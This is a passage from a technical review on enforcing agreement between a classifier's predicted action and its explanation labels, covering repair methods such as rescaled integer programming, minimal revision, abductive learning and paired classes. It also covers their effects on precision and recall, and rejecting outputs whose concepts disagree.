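The action and the reasons may come from separate models, whose probabilities are hard to compare. A model with 274 classes usually spreads its probability more thinly than one with eight. Adding up the raw probabilities therefore tends to favor the model with fewer classes, even if the other is more reliable.

*Consistent Joint Decision-Making with Heterogeneous Learning Models* (Faghihi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tested ways to correct this in integer linear programming. One multiplies each model's probabilities by N, the number of classes that model can choose from. Another multiplies them by N divided by their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread, so that confident models count for more. A third multiplies them by the model's accuracy on held-out data.

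Faghihi and Kordjamshidi compared the methods on three main tasks. The first labels pictures at two levels, such as "flower" and a type of flower. The second, OK-VQA, uses four levels of object labels. The third, ProPara, tracks where things are and what happens to them in descriptions of natural processes. The table gives the average score for single decisions and the share of sets of linked decisions in which every decision was right. "Rescaled" is the variant they chose for each task.

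| Task | Single decisions: separate / basic / rescaled | Whole sets right: separate / basic / rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, flowers, food | 70.5 / 70.3 / 70.6 | 53.4 / 54.5 / 54.5 |
| OK-VQA | 54.6 / 50.2 / 54.6 | 54.0 / 51.2 / 58.3 |
| ProPara | 70.5 / 69.5 / 70.0 | 23.3 / 29.9 / 30.9 |

Enforcing consistency hardly improved single decisions and sometimes made them worse, but with rescaling it raised the share of fully correct sets on all three tasks. The largest gain was on ProPara, where the repair raised the share of decisions that satisfied the constraints from 45% to 100%. Basic integer programming lowered both measures on OK-VQA.

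The changes were often wrong. On ProPara, the basic program changed 217 decisions about location. About 20% of these changes corrected an error, while 36% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another. A repair can create more errors than it removes and still produce more sets in which every answer is right.

For classifiers that predict an action and a list of reasons, rescaling should matter most when the action has several classes, such as the four grades of edema, and each reason is a yes/no label. Faghihi and Kordjamshidi warn that rescaling may not help when all decisions are yes/no, as they are in BDD-OIA.

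Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues compared integer programming at inference with methods that teach the rules during training. Integer programming did better on most of their tasks and left no rule violations. It did worse when the network's original probabilities were very inaccurate, as in a task where the network had to learn to recognize digits with only the sum of each pair as a label. Applying a rule at inference can't pick out the right answer if the network's probabilities don't help distinguish one digit from another.

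### Flipping as few labels as possible

**Minimal revision** looks for the agreeing output closest to the original:

1. Treat the action and each reason as a label that the program can change.
2. Give each change a cost, for example 1.
3. Output the agreeing combination with the lowest total cost.

In the stop/go example, keeping "stop" takes three edits, because the program must remove "green light" and "clear road" and add a reason to stop. Changing "stop" to "go" takes only one. The smallest edit is therefore the most dangerous, unless the designer fixes the action in advance. If the action is fixed at "stop", adding "red light" and adding "pedestrian" are equally small edits, so the program also needs a way to choose between them.

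*ROAD-R* reports a test of this method on driving videos, using six models that broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. Flipping the fewest labels lowered every model's detection score, in one case from 30.5 to 30.1 out of 100. The researchers then set a larger penalty for flipping labels that the model usually detects well. With these weights, no model scored lower than before the repair, but the largest gain was only about 0.2 points. The repair problem is NP-complete, but the solver took about a millisecond at most.

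Another natural penalty for changing a label is the log-odds of the original label, |ln(p/(1 − p))|, which is small when the classifier is unsure. The penalty is then 2.20 for keeping "stop" and 0.20 for switching to "go". With these penalties and a threshold of 0.5, minimal revision and joint decoding always choose the same output, so weighting by confidence does not prevent the dangerous switch.

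**Abductive learning** uses minimal revision during training. Abduction means reasoning from a known result back to facts that would explain it. In *BDD-OIA*, a worked example from the ABLkit software library, the known result is the human action label. The network predicts the 21 reasons, and a set of rules derives the actions from them. If these actions differ from the label, the program looks for a set of reasons that fits the label, changing no more than three. It picks the candidate with the lowest sum of −log p, which is the most probable if the reasons are independent. The network then trains on the revised reasons.

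At inference there is no human label, so a repair of this kind has to use the predicted action. Limiting the number of changes keeps the search small, because there are 1,561 ways to change between one and three of 21 reasons, compared with about 2.1 million possible sets of reasons. But the limit can leave no solution, as a limit of two would in the stop/go example, which needs exactly three changes.

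Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, replace the search with a prediction. They note that earlier versions of abductive learning query the rules repeatedly, and that the number of queries grows exponentially with output size. These versions usually handle fewer than ten output labels. Hu and colleagues add a layer that flags the labels most likely to be wrong. The program blanks the flagged labels, and a single solver call fills them in. Training rewards the layer when blanking its flagged labels makes the output more consistent, and penalizes it for flagging too many.

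On Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.6% for a simple network to 97.4%, while inference time rose from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds. Driving explanations are harder for this method. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so the rules determine what goes in the blanks. But if the program blanks the six BDD-OIA reasons for stopping, 63 combinations of them would support "stop", and the rules alone don't determine which is true.

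Newer work applies abduction at inference to models that disagree about the same object. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which model to trust for which class. The method keeps as many predictions as it can while holding the rate of contradictions below a limit δ. Integer programming solves this problem exactly, and a greedy search solves it approximately but faster. On 15 sets of simulated aerial images, the method improved the F1 score by an average of 13.6% and accuracy by 16.6% over the best single model.

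The limit δ allows some contradictions to remain if removing them would discard too many predictions. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) keeps this limit and judges consistency by only one kind of rule, that an object can't belong to two classes. This makes the method easy to apply in a new setting, but such a rule can't detect a mismatch between an action and its reason.

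Some driving models state a decision in words, then revise it before acting. *Commit2Drive* (2026) mentions CF-VLA, which does this by reasoning about alternatives. Such a revision helps only if the error is in the stated decision rather than the planned motion.

### Training on whole pairs

A designer who can retrain the classifier can avoid separate outputs altogether. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, treat each pair of an action and an explanation as a single class:

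1. Collect training examples that each have an input, an action and an explanation.
2. Give every pair that occurs its own class, such as "reject the loan: insufficient salary".
3. Train any ordinary classifier on these classes.
4. At inference, predict one class and split it back into its action and explanation.

If the list of classes contains only the pairs of actions and explanations found in the training data, the classifier can't output any other pair. If the explanation agrees with the action in every training pair, it will also agree in every output. Inference needs no solver, and most of the work is in collecting the explanations.

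Hind and colleagues tested this on tic-tac-toe, with 4,520 board positions. A simple set of rules chose the best move and gave one of four reasons for it: it wins, blocks the opponent, creates a threat or takes an empty square. Pairing each of the nine squares with each reason gave 36 classes. A small neural network trained only on moves chose the right move 96.5% of the time. After training on the pairs, it chose the right move 97.4% of the time and the right reason 96.3% of the time.

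The second test used about 10,000 applications for home loans. The data had no explanations, so Hind and colleagues derived them from two rules that predict repayment with 72% accuracy. They then changed the roughly 28% of repayment labels that disagreed with the rules. On the altered data, training on pairs raised accuracy on the action from 99.2% to 99.6%, and the explanations were 99.4% accurate. These figures show that a classifier can learn simple rules together with the matching reasons, but they are weak evidence of how well it would predict who will repay a loan.

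*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) later used more than 30 explanations, again derived from rules. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, stayed close to 100% accurate on both actions and explanations. LightGBM, another tree-based method, became unstable, and its accuracy on actions was sometimes 40 points lower than when it predicted actions alone. Only about 10% of the training examples needed an explanation, because a second model could fill in the missing ones with little loss of accuracy.

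A valid pair may still not fit the input, as with any rule for agreement. For example, "centre square: win" is false on a board where the centre doesn't win. The pair must also have appeared in the training data. BDD-OIA has far more possible combinations of actions and reasons than training images, so a rare but correct combination may have no class.

Splitting an action into many classes can also change which action the classifier predicts. Suppose a classifier gives "stop: red light" a probability of 0.25, "stop: pedestrian" 0.2, "stop: traffic sign" 0.15 and "go: green light" 0.4. The most probable pair is "go: green light", although the three stopping pairs add up to 0.6. The designer can prevent this by adding up the probabilities of each action's pairs, choosing the action with the highest total and then choosing the most probable explanation for that action, so the output is still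 a pair from the list.

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, tried versions of TED without paired classes. One has separate outputs for the action and the explanation, and another takes both from similar training examples. Their skin cancer data had three diagnoses and 47 groups of similar-looking images, which served as explanations. Predicting the diagnosis and the group separately can give a mismatched pair. Because each group belonged to only one diagnosis, predicting the group and looking up its diagnosis would prevent this.

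Pairing also preserves any disagreement in the training data. Such disagreement can arise when people add explanations to decisions someone else already made. Hind, Wei and Zhang leave open what to do when a classifier trained on such data predicts a pair that disagrees. They suggest, as one option, discarding the conflicting explanations and letting a second model fill in new ones from the assigned actions.

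## How each repair changes precision and recall

Every repair removes stated reasons, adds new ones or does both, so its effect on the scores depends only on how many edits it makes and how many of the edited reasons were correct. Let TP be the number of stated reasons that are correct, S the number of stated reasons and T the number of reasons in the human labels. Then

P = TP/S, R = TP/T, F1 = 2TP/(S + T).

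### Deleting reasons

Suppose a repair deletes d reasons, and a share q of them were correct. T stays the same, so recall becomes (TP − qd)/T. Recall therefore falls unless every deleted reason was wrong, in which case it doesn't change.

Precision rises exactly when

(TP − qd)/(S − d) > TP/S.

Multiplying out and cancelling S·TP leaves q < TP/S, which is q < P. F1 rises exactly when

2(TP − qd)/(S + T − d) > 2TP/(S + T),

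and the same steps give q < TP/(S + T), which is half the old F1. This threshold is always lower than P because it has the same numerator and a larger denominator. If q lies between the two thresholds, deletion raises precision and lowers F1.

Suppose a classifier states 600 correct reasons and 400 wrong ones, and misses another 300 correct ones. Deleting some of its stated reasons raises precision if the share of deleted reasons that are correct is below 0.60, and raises F1 if that share is below about 0.32. The table shows three ways of deleting 150 reasons.

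| Deleted reasons | q | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 30 correct, 120 wrong | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 75 correct, 75 wrong | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 105 correct, 45 wrong | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove the precision condition for any rule that flags a trained model's labels as wrong, and they also give the size of the changes. If the repair deletes a share s of the stated reasons, precision changes by

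(s/(1 − s)) · (P − q),

and recall falls by q·s·R/P. In the first deletion above, s is 0.15, so precision gains 0.071 and recall loses 0.033. The proofs don't assume that errors on different labels are independent.

Deleting stated reasons raises F1 only if the share of deleted reasons that are correct is below half the current F1. Half the F1 is at most 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5, more than half of the reasons that a calibrated classifier states are correct. Deleting stated reasons at random would therefore lower F1. Deleting those that conflict with the action can raise it only if a conflict is strong evidence that the reason is wrong.

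### Adding reasons

If a repair adds m reasons and a share q of them are correct, recall becomes (TP + qm)/T, which is never lower than before. The conditions for the other two scores mirror those for deletion:

- Precision rises when (TP + qm)/(S + m) > TP/S, which simplifies to q > P.
- F1 rises when 2(TP + qm)/(S + T + m) > 2TP/(S + T), which simplifies to q > F1/2.

Suppose the same classifier gets 100 extra reasons. If 40 are correct, precision falls from 0.60 to 0.58, recall rises from 0.67 to 0.71 and F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.64. If only 20 are correct, recall still rises to 0.69, but F1 drops to 0.62.

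The same threshold appears in work on classifiers without an agreement rule. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a calibrated classifier gets its best F1 by marking a label as present whenever the label's probability is at least half of that best F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result more briefly by setting the derivative of F1 with respect to the threshold to zero.

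An addition repair may raise F1 only because the classifier's threshold was too high. If the best F1 is 0.64, the best threshold is half that, 0.32, so a classifier that uses 0.5 outputs too few reasons before any repair. Lowering the threshold for every label might raise F1 as much without any rule. A fair test should compare the repair with a threshold change that produces the same number of reasons.

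Many repairs both delete and add stated reasons. If a repair changes the number of correct stated reasons by g and the total number of stated reasons by Δ, precision rises when g > P·Δ and F1 rises when g > (F1/2)·Δ, where P and F1 are the precision and F1 before the repair. If the repair replaces each deleted reason with one new reason, Δ is zero, so precision, recall and F1 all rise if it adds more correct reasons than it removes.

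### When the action is wrong

q depends heavily on whether the predicted action is correct, because most repairs use that action to decide which reasons to delete. Suppose a car must either stop or go, and every correct reason supports the correct action. When the classifier predicts the right action, strict deletion removes only reasons for the other action, all of which are wrong. When it predicts the wrong action, strict deletion removes every correct reason it gave and keeps the wrong reasons that support the mistake. For example, if a pedestrian is crossing and the classifier outputs "go" with the reasons "pedestrian" and "clear road", strict deletion removes "pedestrian" and keeps "clear road".

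Consider again the 600 correct and 400 wrong reasons. Suppose 200 of the wrong reasons support the correct action, such as "red light" when the real cause is a pedestrian, the other 200 support the opposite action, and the action errors are spread evenly across all these reasons.

At 95% action accuracy, deletion removes 30 correct reasons (5% of them) and 200 wrong ones. Of the wrong reasons, 190 come from images where the predicted action is right and 10 from images where it is wrong. At 70% accuracy, deletion removes 180 correct reasons and still 200 wrong ones.

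| Action accuracy | Correct reasons deleted | Wrong reasons deleted | q | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no repair | – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 30 | 200 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 180 | 200 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

In this example, deletion raises F1 only if action accuracy is above about 85%, but it raises precision at any accuracy above 50%. An engineer who looked only at precision would approve deletion at 70% accuracy, even though it removes almost a third of the correct reasons.

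Overall action accuracy is also too optimistic a guide, because wrong actions cause more than their share of the conflicts. At 95% accuracy, images with a wrong action are 5% of the total but account for 40 of the 230 deletions, or 17%. At 70% accuracy, they account for 63% of deletions. Real errors are probably less evenly spread than the example assumes. Since the two heads share features, a network that mistakes the action may also give reasons that support the mistake. Deletion doesn't change such an output because it already agrees, so fewer correct reasons are at risk. The safest way to find q is to run the repair on held-out images and count how many of the deleted reasons the annotators had marked.

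Errors in the rule also raise q. Suppose the lists make "green light" incompatible with "stop", and 30 of the 600 correct reasons are "green light" in scenes where the car rightly stops for a pedestrian. At 95% action accuracy, deletion then removes 57 correct reasons, compared with 30 if the rule had no errors.

When rules link reasons to each other, one wrong repair can cause further errors. *G-SHARE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing human-factor events, repairs a series of intermediate answers so that they fit each other and the final diagnosis. Some of its rules are prerequisites, which make a step valid only if earlier steps had certain outcomes. Changing one correct answer can therefore invalidate later answers that were also correct.

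For edema, the harm depends on whether the predicted grade is too low or too high. If a patient has moderate edema with septal lines and the classifier predicts "mild", deletion removes the septal lines, which are the correct finding. If it predicts "severe", deletion removes nothing, because no finding is incompatible with the highest grade, but addition would falsely state air bronchograms or parenchymal opacity. Such mistakes are common. In *Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence*, the network trained without consistency penalties predicted the right grade for only 52% of the test images, while its accuracy on the individual findings ranged from 65% to 87%. These figures aren't directly comparable, since there are four grades and each finding is a yes/no label, but they give little reason to let the grade overrule the findings.

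Action errors also affect addition. A reason added to support a wrong action is always wrong if the labels obey the rule, so q can't exceed the action accuracy on the images that the repair changes. Even when the action is right, the program may pick the wrong reason. If it picks correctly in 40% of those cases, q is 0.38 at 95% action accuracy and 0.28 at 70%. With an F1 threshold of 0.32, the repair raises F1 at 95% action accuracy but lowers it at 70%.

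### The cost of going from lenient to strict

A strict rule usually makes all the edits that a more lenient version makes, plus some more, so the choice between them should depend only on the extra edits. Strict deletion gives a higher F1 than lenient deletion only if the share of correct reasons among the extra deletions is below half of the lenient version's F1.

Suppose the classifier with 70% action accuracy predicts the right action 90% of the time on the half of the reasons where it is confident and 50% of the time on the other half. A lenient repair deletes conflicting reasons only in the confident half. It removes 30 correct and 100 wrong reasons, which raises precision to 0.66 and F1 to 0.64. The strict repair also removes 150 correct and 100 wrong reasons from the uncertain half. This raises precision to 0.68 but lowers recall from 0.63 to 0.47 and F1 from 0.64 to 0.55.

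The lenient version leaves 250 reasons in the output that conflict with the predicted action. These lower its agreement score, but 60% of them are correct, and readers can take the conflict as a sign that the action is doubtful.

A repair that enforces only compatibility deletes reasons, so it can't raise recall, while one that enforces only sufficiency adds reasons, so it can't lower recall. The edema network without penalties produced about 0.51 incompatible findings per image and lacked direct support on about 5% of images, so enforcing compatibility would require roughly ten times as many edits as enforcing sufficiency.

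### Rare reasons and the choice of average

All the thresholds so far use totals over every label. If F1 is instead computed for each label and then averaged, each label has its own threshold, equal to half of that label's F1. Rare labels tend to have low F1 scores and therefore low thresholds.

Suppose the 600 correct, 400 wrong and 300 missed reasons come from two labels:

| Label | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 | Threshold |
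|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 570 | 330 | 230 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| rare | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The average F1 of the two labels is 0.49. If a repair adds the rare label to 100 images and is right on 20 of them, q is 0.20. This is above the rare label's threshold, so that label's F1 rises to 0.33 and the average rises to 0.50. But q is below the overall threshold of 0.32, so overall F1 falls from 0.63 to 0.62. Deleting the rare label from 50 images, when it was correct on 10 of them, raises overall F1 to 0.64 but lowers the rare label's F1 to 0.27.

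The BDD-OIA labels vary widely in frequency. Xu and colleagues give 7,805 occurrences for the most common, "traffic light is green", and 150 for the rarest, "no lane on the left". The spread is large even if some of their counts are in the wrong rows. If two labels have the same precision and recall, losing one correct reason lowers F1 about 52 times as much for a label with 150 occurrences as for one with 7,805.

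Averaging F1 per label can also reward useless explanations. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives every image the same probability of having a label, it maximises its expected F1 by marking the label on every image. For a label that applies to 3% of images, this gives an F1 of 0.06 instead of 0. A repair that added rare reasons to many explanations could thus raise the average while giving readers almost no information.

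A third option is to compute F1 for each image and average the results. The threshold is then half of that image's F1. Deleting an image's only stated reason lowers the image's score if the reason was correct and leaves it at zero if the reason was wrong, so emptying an explanation never helps. Xu and colleagues' formula for overall F1 averages over "all the predictions", which may mean this version. If so, half of their overall score of 0.422 is only a rough guide to how accurate an edit must be.

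Published F1 averages may not be comparable across papers. In Xu and colleagues' results, the mean F1 over explanation labels is about half the overall F1. But Dong and colleagues trained a network that scored 0.482 on the mean and only 0.047 overall, possibly because their mean also gives credit for correctly marking reasons as absent. A network that states almost no reasons would then score near 0 for present reasons and near 1 for absent ones, which averages to about 0.5. On such a measure, deleting reasons would seem to do almost no harm.

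### The action's own precision and recall

Repairs that don't change the predicted action leave its precision and recall unchanged. Joint decoding can change the action. Each change from "stop" to "go" removes one "stop" prediction and adds one "go" prediction, so it can't raise the recall of "stop" or lower the recall of "go". The earlier conditions on q also apply to each action separately.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images, half of which call for stopping, and gets 90% of each half right. Joint decoding then switches 40 of its outputs from "stop" to "go", 25 correctly and 15 incorrectly.

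| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Precision of "stop" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Recall of "stop" | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Precision of "go" | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Recall of "go" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Missed stops | 50 | 65 |

Accuracy improves because more than half of the switches are correct, and the F1 of both actions rises to 0.91. But the car now fails to stop 65 times instead of 50, so tests of joint decoding on a driving model should report the recall of "stop" separately.

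When there are only two actions, detecting an error also shows which action is right, but with more actions a program may detect an error without being able to correct it. Shakarian and colleagues describe a group of inputs that a model can't tell apart, so it gives them all the most probable class. That class is often wrong, but every other class is wrong even more often. Removing the label can then raise precision, while switching to the next most probable class lowers accuracy. Shakarian and colleagues also prove that moving such inputs into another class can't raise that class's precision if the share of them that belong there is no higher than its current precision.

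Joint decoding can, however, avoid the worst effect of deletion on the reasons, because if it corrects a wrong action, the reasons that support the right action can stay. How often this happens depends on how well the program estimates which combinations of labels are likely. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and colleagues, 2025) feeds the outputs of separate label classifiers into a model that predicts labels jointly, which can capture correlations that a simple product of the classifiers' probabilities ignores.

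### Measurements of strict and lenient repair

A literature search found no study that applied both strict and lenient rules to the same classifier's explanation labels at test time and compared their precision and recall. The effects described here are therefore derived rather than measured. Some similar experiments used other kinds of labels.

In the *ROAD-R* test, flipping the fewest labels lowered every model's detection score, while weighting the flips by reliability did not. Both methods are strict repairs, since they end with all the rules satisfied. The detection score averages precision over many cut-offs, so it doesn't show separately how precision and recall changed. Still, the difference between the methods fits the derivation, in which the result depends on whether the flipped labels were wrong when every repair must satisfy the same rules.

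The closest test of leniency is in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023). Its networks classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, driving, or travel by bus or train. A program learns rules for when a prediction is probably wrong, for example because the speed is too high for the predicted class. It changes the flagged predictions to "unknown" and may then assign them a new class. A setting ε limits how much recall each class may lose, so a higher ε lets the program change more predictions to "unknown".

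As Xi and colleagues raised ε, their limit on lost recall, precision rose and recall fell, but never by more than ε. Recall often fell much less than their formula predicted. F1 peaked at different values of ε for different classes, and they suggest a lower ε where recall matters more and a higher one where false alarms do more harm. For driving explanations, this would mean deleting "obstacle: person" less readily than "road is clear". This evidence is indirect because the rules check a single predicted class, not an explanation.

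Contradictions also reveal only a small part of a model's errors. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that give each image a broad label, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". On its military vehicle images, the two labels contradicted each other in 126 of 1,621 cases, but the specific label was wrong in about 740. Checking for contradictions would therefore find at most 17% of the wrong specific labels, and at most 8% and 7% on the other two datasets. The paper's own rules detected errors with F1 scores of 66% to 83%, but they also used the outputs of additional models.

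A direct test would need no new training. Researchers could take one trained BDD-OIA network and apply deletion, addition and joint decoding to the same test images, each with a strict and a lenient rule. For each repair, they would report q separately for images with right and wrong actions, precision and recall for every label, and the result of simply changing the threshold to leave the same number of stated reasons as the repair does.

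## Rejecting outputs whose explanation disagrees

A system can treat a disagreement between the action and the explanation as a warning that the action may be wrong, instead of a fault to repair. It can then withhold the output or pass the input to a person. For example, a hospital can send a scan to a radiologist when the predicted grade and the findings disagree. In a moving car there is no time to consult a person, so the system needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down.

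In one respect, rejecting an output is easier than repairing it, because the system doesn't have to work out whether the action or the explanation is wrong. But rejection lowers coverage, so whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how often the rejected outputs are wrong, and on whether a simpler test would have rejected the same ones.

### A check built from shared concepts

Nanda and colleagues tested this idea in July 2020 on CIFAR-10 and two similar sets of small images: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains ten kinds of clothing. Their check uses the concepts described earlier, which stand for features that some classes share, and has five steps:

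1. Define one concept for every pair of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and each class belongs to nine of them.
2. Take a network that already predicts the class, and attach a new layer to one of its hidden layers. The new layer outputs a probability for each concept.
3. Train only the new layer. The targets follow from the class labels, so for a photograph of a dog, the nine concepts that involve dogs are 1 and the other 36 are 0.
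4. When the network runs on a new image, mark a concept as present if its probability is above 0.5.
5. Accept the prediction if the detected concepts pass the overlap rule at threshold t.

With ten classes and t = 1, the layer must detect exactly the right nine concepts and none of the other 36.

The whole process is automatic because nobody has to name the concepts or label images with them. But people may not recognise the concepts. One of the 45 stands for whatever dogs and trucks share and the other eight classes lack, and it is hard to say what that could be. A user told that the layer failed to detect "dog/truck" therefore learns almost nothing about the picture.

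The new layer is in effect a second classifier, because each class has its own pattern of concepts. Nanda and colleagues note the similarity to error-correcting output codes, which represent each class by a string of 0s and 1s with some redundancy. The two classifiers disagree when the second one's output matches a different class or no class.

### Accuracy against coverage

A selective classifier scores each of its outputs, gives the output if the score reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Here the score is the share of matching concepts. The table shows accuracy on all images, on those that pass the check, and on those that fail it, with the share of images in brackets.

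| Dataset | All images | Accepted | Rejected | Ceiling for accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.93 (91%) | 0.48 (9%) | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.99 (70%) | 0.77 (30%) | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.65 (84%) | 0.30 (16%) | 0.71 |

The last column applies a formula, used in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), for the highest accuracy that rejecting outputs can achieve. A perfect score would reject every wrong output before any right one. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is a, the outputs accepted at coverage c would then have an accuracy of 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c otherwise. Rejecting images at random would leave accuracy unchanged. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the check achieves about half of the possible improvement over random rejection, and on Fashion-MNIST almost nine-tenths.

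Of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, the check rejects about 900, of which roughly 470 are errors and 430 are correct predictions. About 640 other errors pass, so most of the network's errors come with matching concepts. On Fashion-MNIST, whose test set is the same size, the check rejects about nine in ten errors, but it also rejects about 2,300 correct predictions.

Raising t makes the rule stricter, so coverage falls and accuracy on the accepted images rises. The plots in the paper's appendix show this, but a sentence in its discussion has both effects backwards.

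For CIFAR-100, Nanda and colleagues set t at 0.98, which is far more lenient than it looks. One hundred classes form 4,950 pairs (the paper prints 4,095, apparently a slip), and each class belongs to 99 of them. If the layer detects no concepts, its output still matches the predicted class's concepts on the other 4,851 pairs, which is exactly 98%. A prediction therefore passes whenever the layer detects at least as many of the predicted class's concepts as of other concepts, even if it detects none of either.

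This may partly explain why the check did worse against adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network predict the wrong class. It rejected about half of them on CIFAR-100. On the other two datasets it rejected at least 98%, except for one type of attack on CIFAR-10, where it rejected 41%.

### Passing rejected inputs to people

Nanda and colleagues also asked 150 crowd workers to classify 344 of the CIFAR-10 images after seeing each for one second. The workers were right 91.25% of the time on images that had passed the check and 83.19% on images that had failed it. They also disagreed with each other more on the rejected images, many of which are hard to recognise.

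Handing rejected inputs to a person improves accuracy only if the person does better on them than the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the network is right on only 48% of the rejected images, which should be easy to beat. If the workers labelled those images and the network labelled the rest, the combined accuracy would be about 92%, compared with 89% for the network alone and 90.5% for the workers alone. On Fashion-MNIST, a person would have to be right on more than 77% of the rejected images.

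*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds this comparison into the system. For each input, a selector chooses whether to use the classifier's answer or the person's, and its training accounts for the person's mistakes. Such a selector could also use disagreement between the action and the explanation as a signal.

People can also use a warning without taking over the whole decision. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, asked participants to read a model's explanation and judge whether it had correctly answered a question about an image they couldn't see. Adding a score for the explanation's quality raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. This suggests that a visible warning can be useful even when a system has no one to hand the case to.

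### Named reasons and the choice of threshold

Around the end of 2019, Nanda and colleagues wrote the earlier version of the check, which used the readable reasons from ConceptNet. They trained the network on classes and reasons together, using CIFAR-10. A network trained only on the classes was right 88.12% of the time.

With t = 1, accuracy on the accepted images was above that baseline. With 60 reasons per class instead of 20, the check accepted fewer images, with higher accuracy. Lowering t to 0.9 made it accept more images, with lower accuracy. As training went on, coverage also rose and accuracy on the accepted images fell, probably because the network learned to output the matching reasons even for images it misclassified.

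Named reasons make a rejection easier to understand. If the network predicts "bird" and the reasons include "propeller", a user can guess that it confused a bird with an aeroplane. But as with "bark" for dogs, "propeller" may mean little more than "looks like an aeroplane".

### The comparison with calibrated confidence

The main objection to the check is that a classifier already produces a probability for its predicted class, which can serve the same purpose. Nanda and colleagues compared the two methods themselves by calibrating the probabilities and accepting the most confident predictions until coverage matched that of the concept check. Accuracy on the accepted images was very similar for both methods.

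They calibrated by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores z by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

This makes the probabilities more realistic, but Rabanser and Papernot show that it has little effect on which inputs a selective classifier accepts, because selection depends on the order of the scores and a single constant barely changes it. The concept check therefore did about as well as the network's ordinary confidence would have with no extra layer.

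The tie makes sense because the concept layer uses the same features as the class prediction and learns from the same labels. When an image looks half like a cat and half like a dog, the class probability drops and the concepts become mixed.

In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, averaging five separately trained networks worked better than ordinary confidence and came closest to the ceiling, because averaging changes the order of the scores. It takes about five times the computation, while the concept check adds one layer. The 2020 figures also may not carry over to current networks. An accuracy of 59% on CIFAR-100 was low even then, and a stronger network may make fewer mistakes that show up in its concepts.

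Later work reached similar results with other kinds of concepts. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, by Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. Each class has K short descriptions, such as "humps on back" for a camel. The method ranks the descriptions of all classes by how well they fit the image and takes the top K. Confidence is the share of these K descriptions that belong to the predicted class.

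On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a right prediction got a higher concept score than a wrong one 80.8% of the time. The best method that used class probabilities did equally well. The concept score helped with confident mistakes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of right predictions, it accepted 69% of wrong ones, compared with 71% to 73% for ordinary confidence. Results on satellite images were mixed, and one version of the concept score accepted more errors than ordinary confidence did.

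*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) adjusted a network's uncertainty according to the strongest concept in each image. The adjusted uncertainty did about as well as most ordinary uncertainty measures until the system had rejected roughly 20% of inputs.

### What the check adds

There is little reason to use an agreement check if the only goal is accuracy on ordinary images. The check is more useful in four other situations.

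An attacker who wants a wrong prediction to pass the concept check must change both the class and the concepts. On CIFAR-10, this required a change to the image about 15 times as large as passing the confidence check did. People spotted these images 85% of the time, but did no better than chance on images altered to change only the class.

A low probability shows only that a prediction is doubtful, while the detected concepts can suggest why. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a standard model confidently labelled a ship next to a road "automobile". The top concepts included "four wheels" and "cargo area", which suggests that the road misled the model. Even unnamed concepts carry some information. Of the rejected CIFAR-10 images on which at most half of the workers agreed, 75% had fewer than six detected concepts, so the layer had found little that fitted any class.

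**Unfamiliar conditions.** Confidence is a worse guide to whether a prediction is correct when new inputs differ from the training data, as Rabanser and Papernot found with corrupted photographs and scans from a different hospital. Shakarian and colleagues argue that a logical contradiction should remain a sign of error in such conditions, because two incompatible labels can't both be right wherever the image comes from. This is plausible for rules without exceptions, but they didn't test it. A contradiction is also weaker evidence that the action is wrong if the new conditions make the predicted reasons unreliable but don't affect the predicted action.

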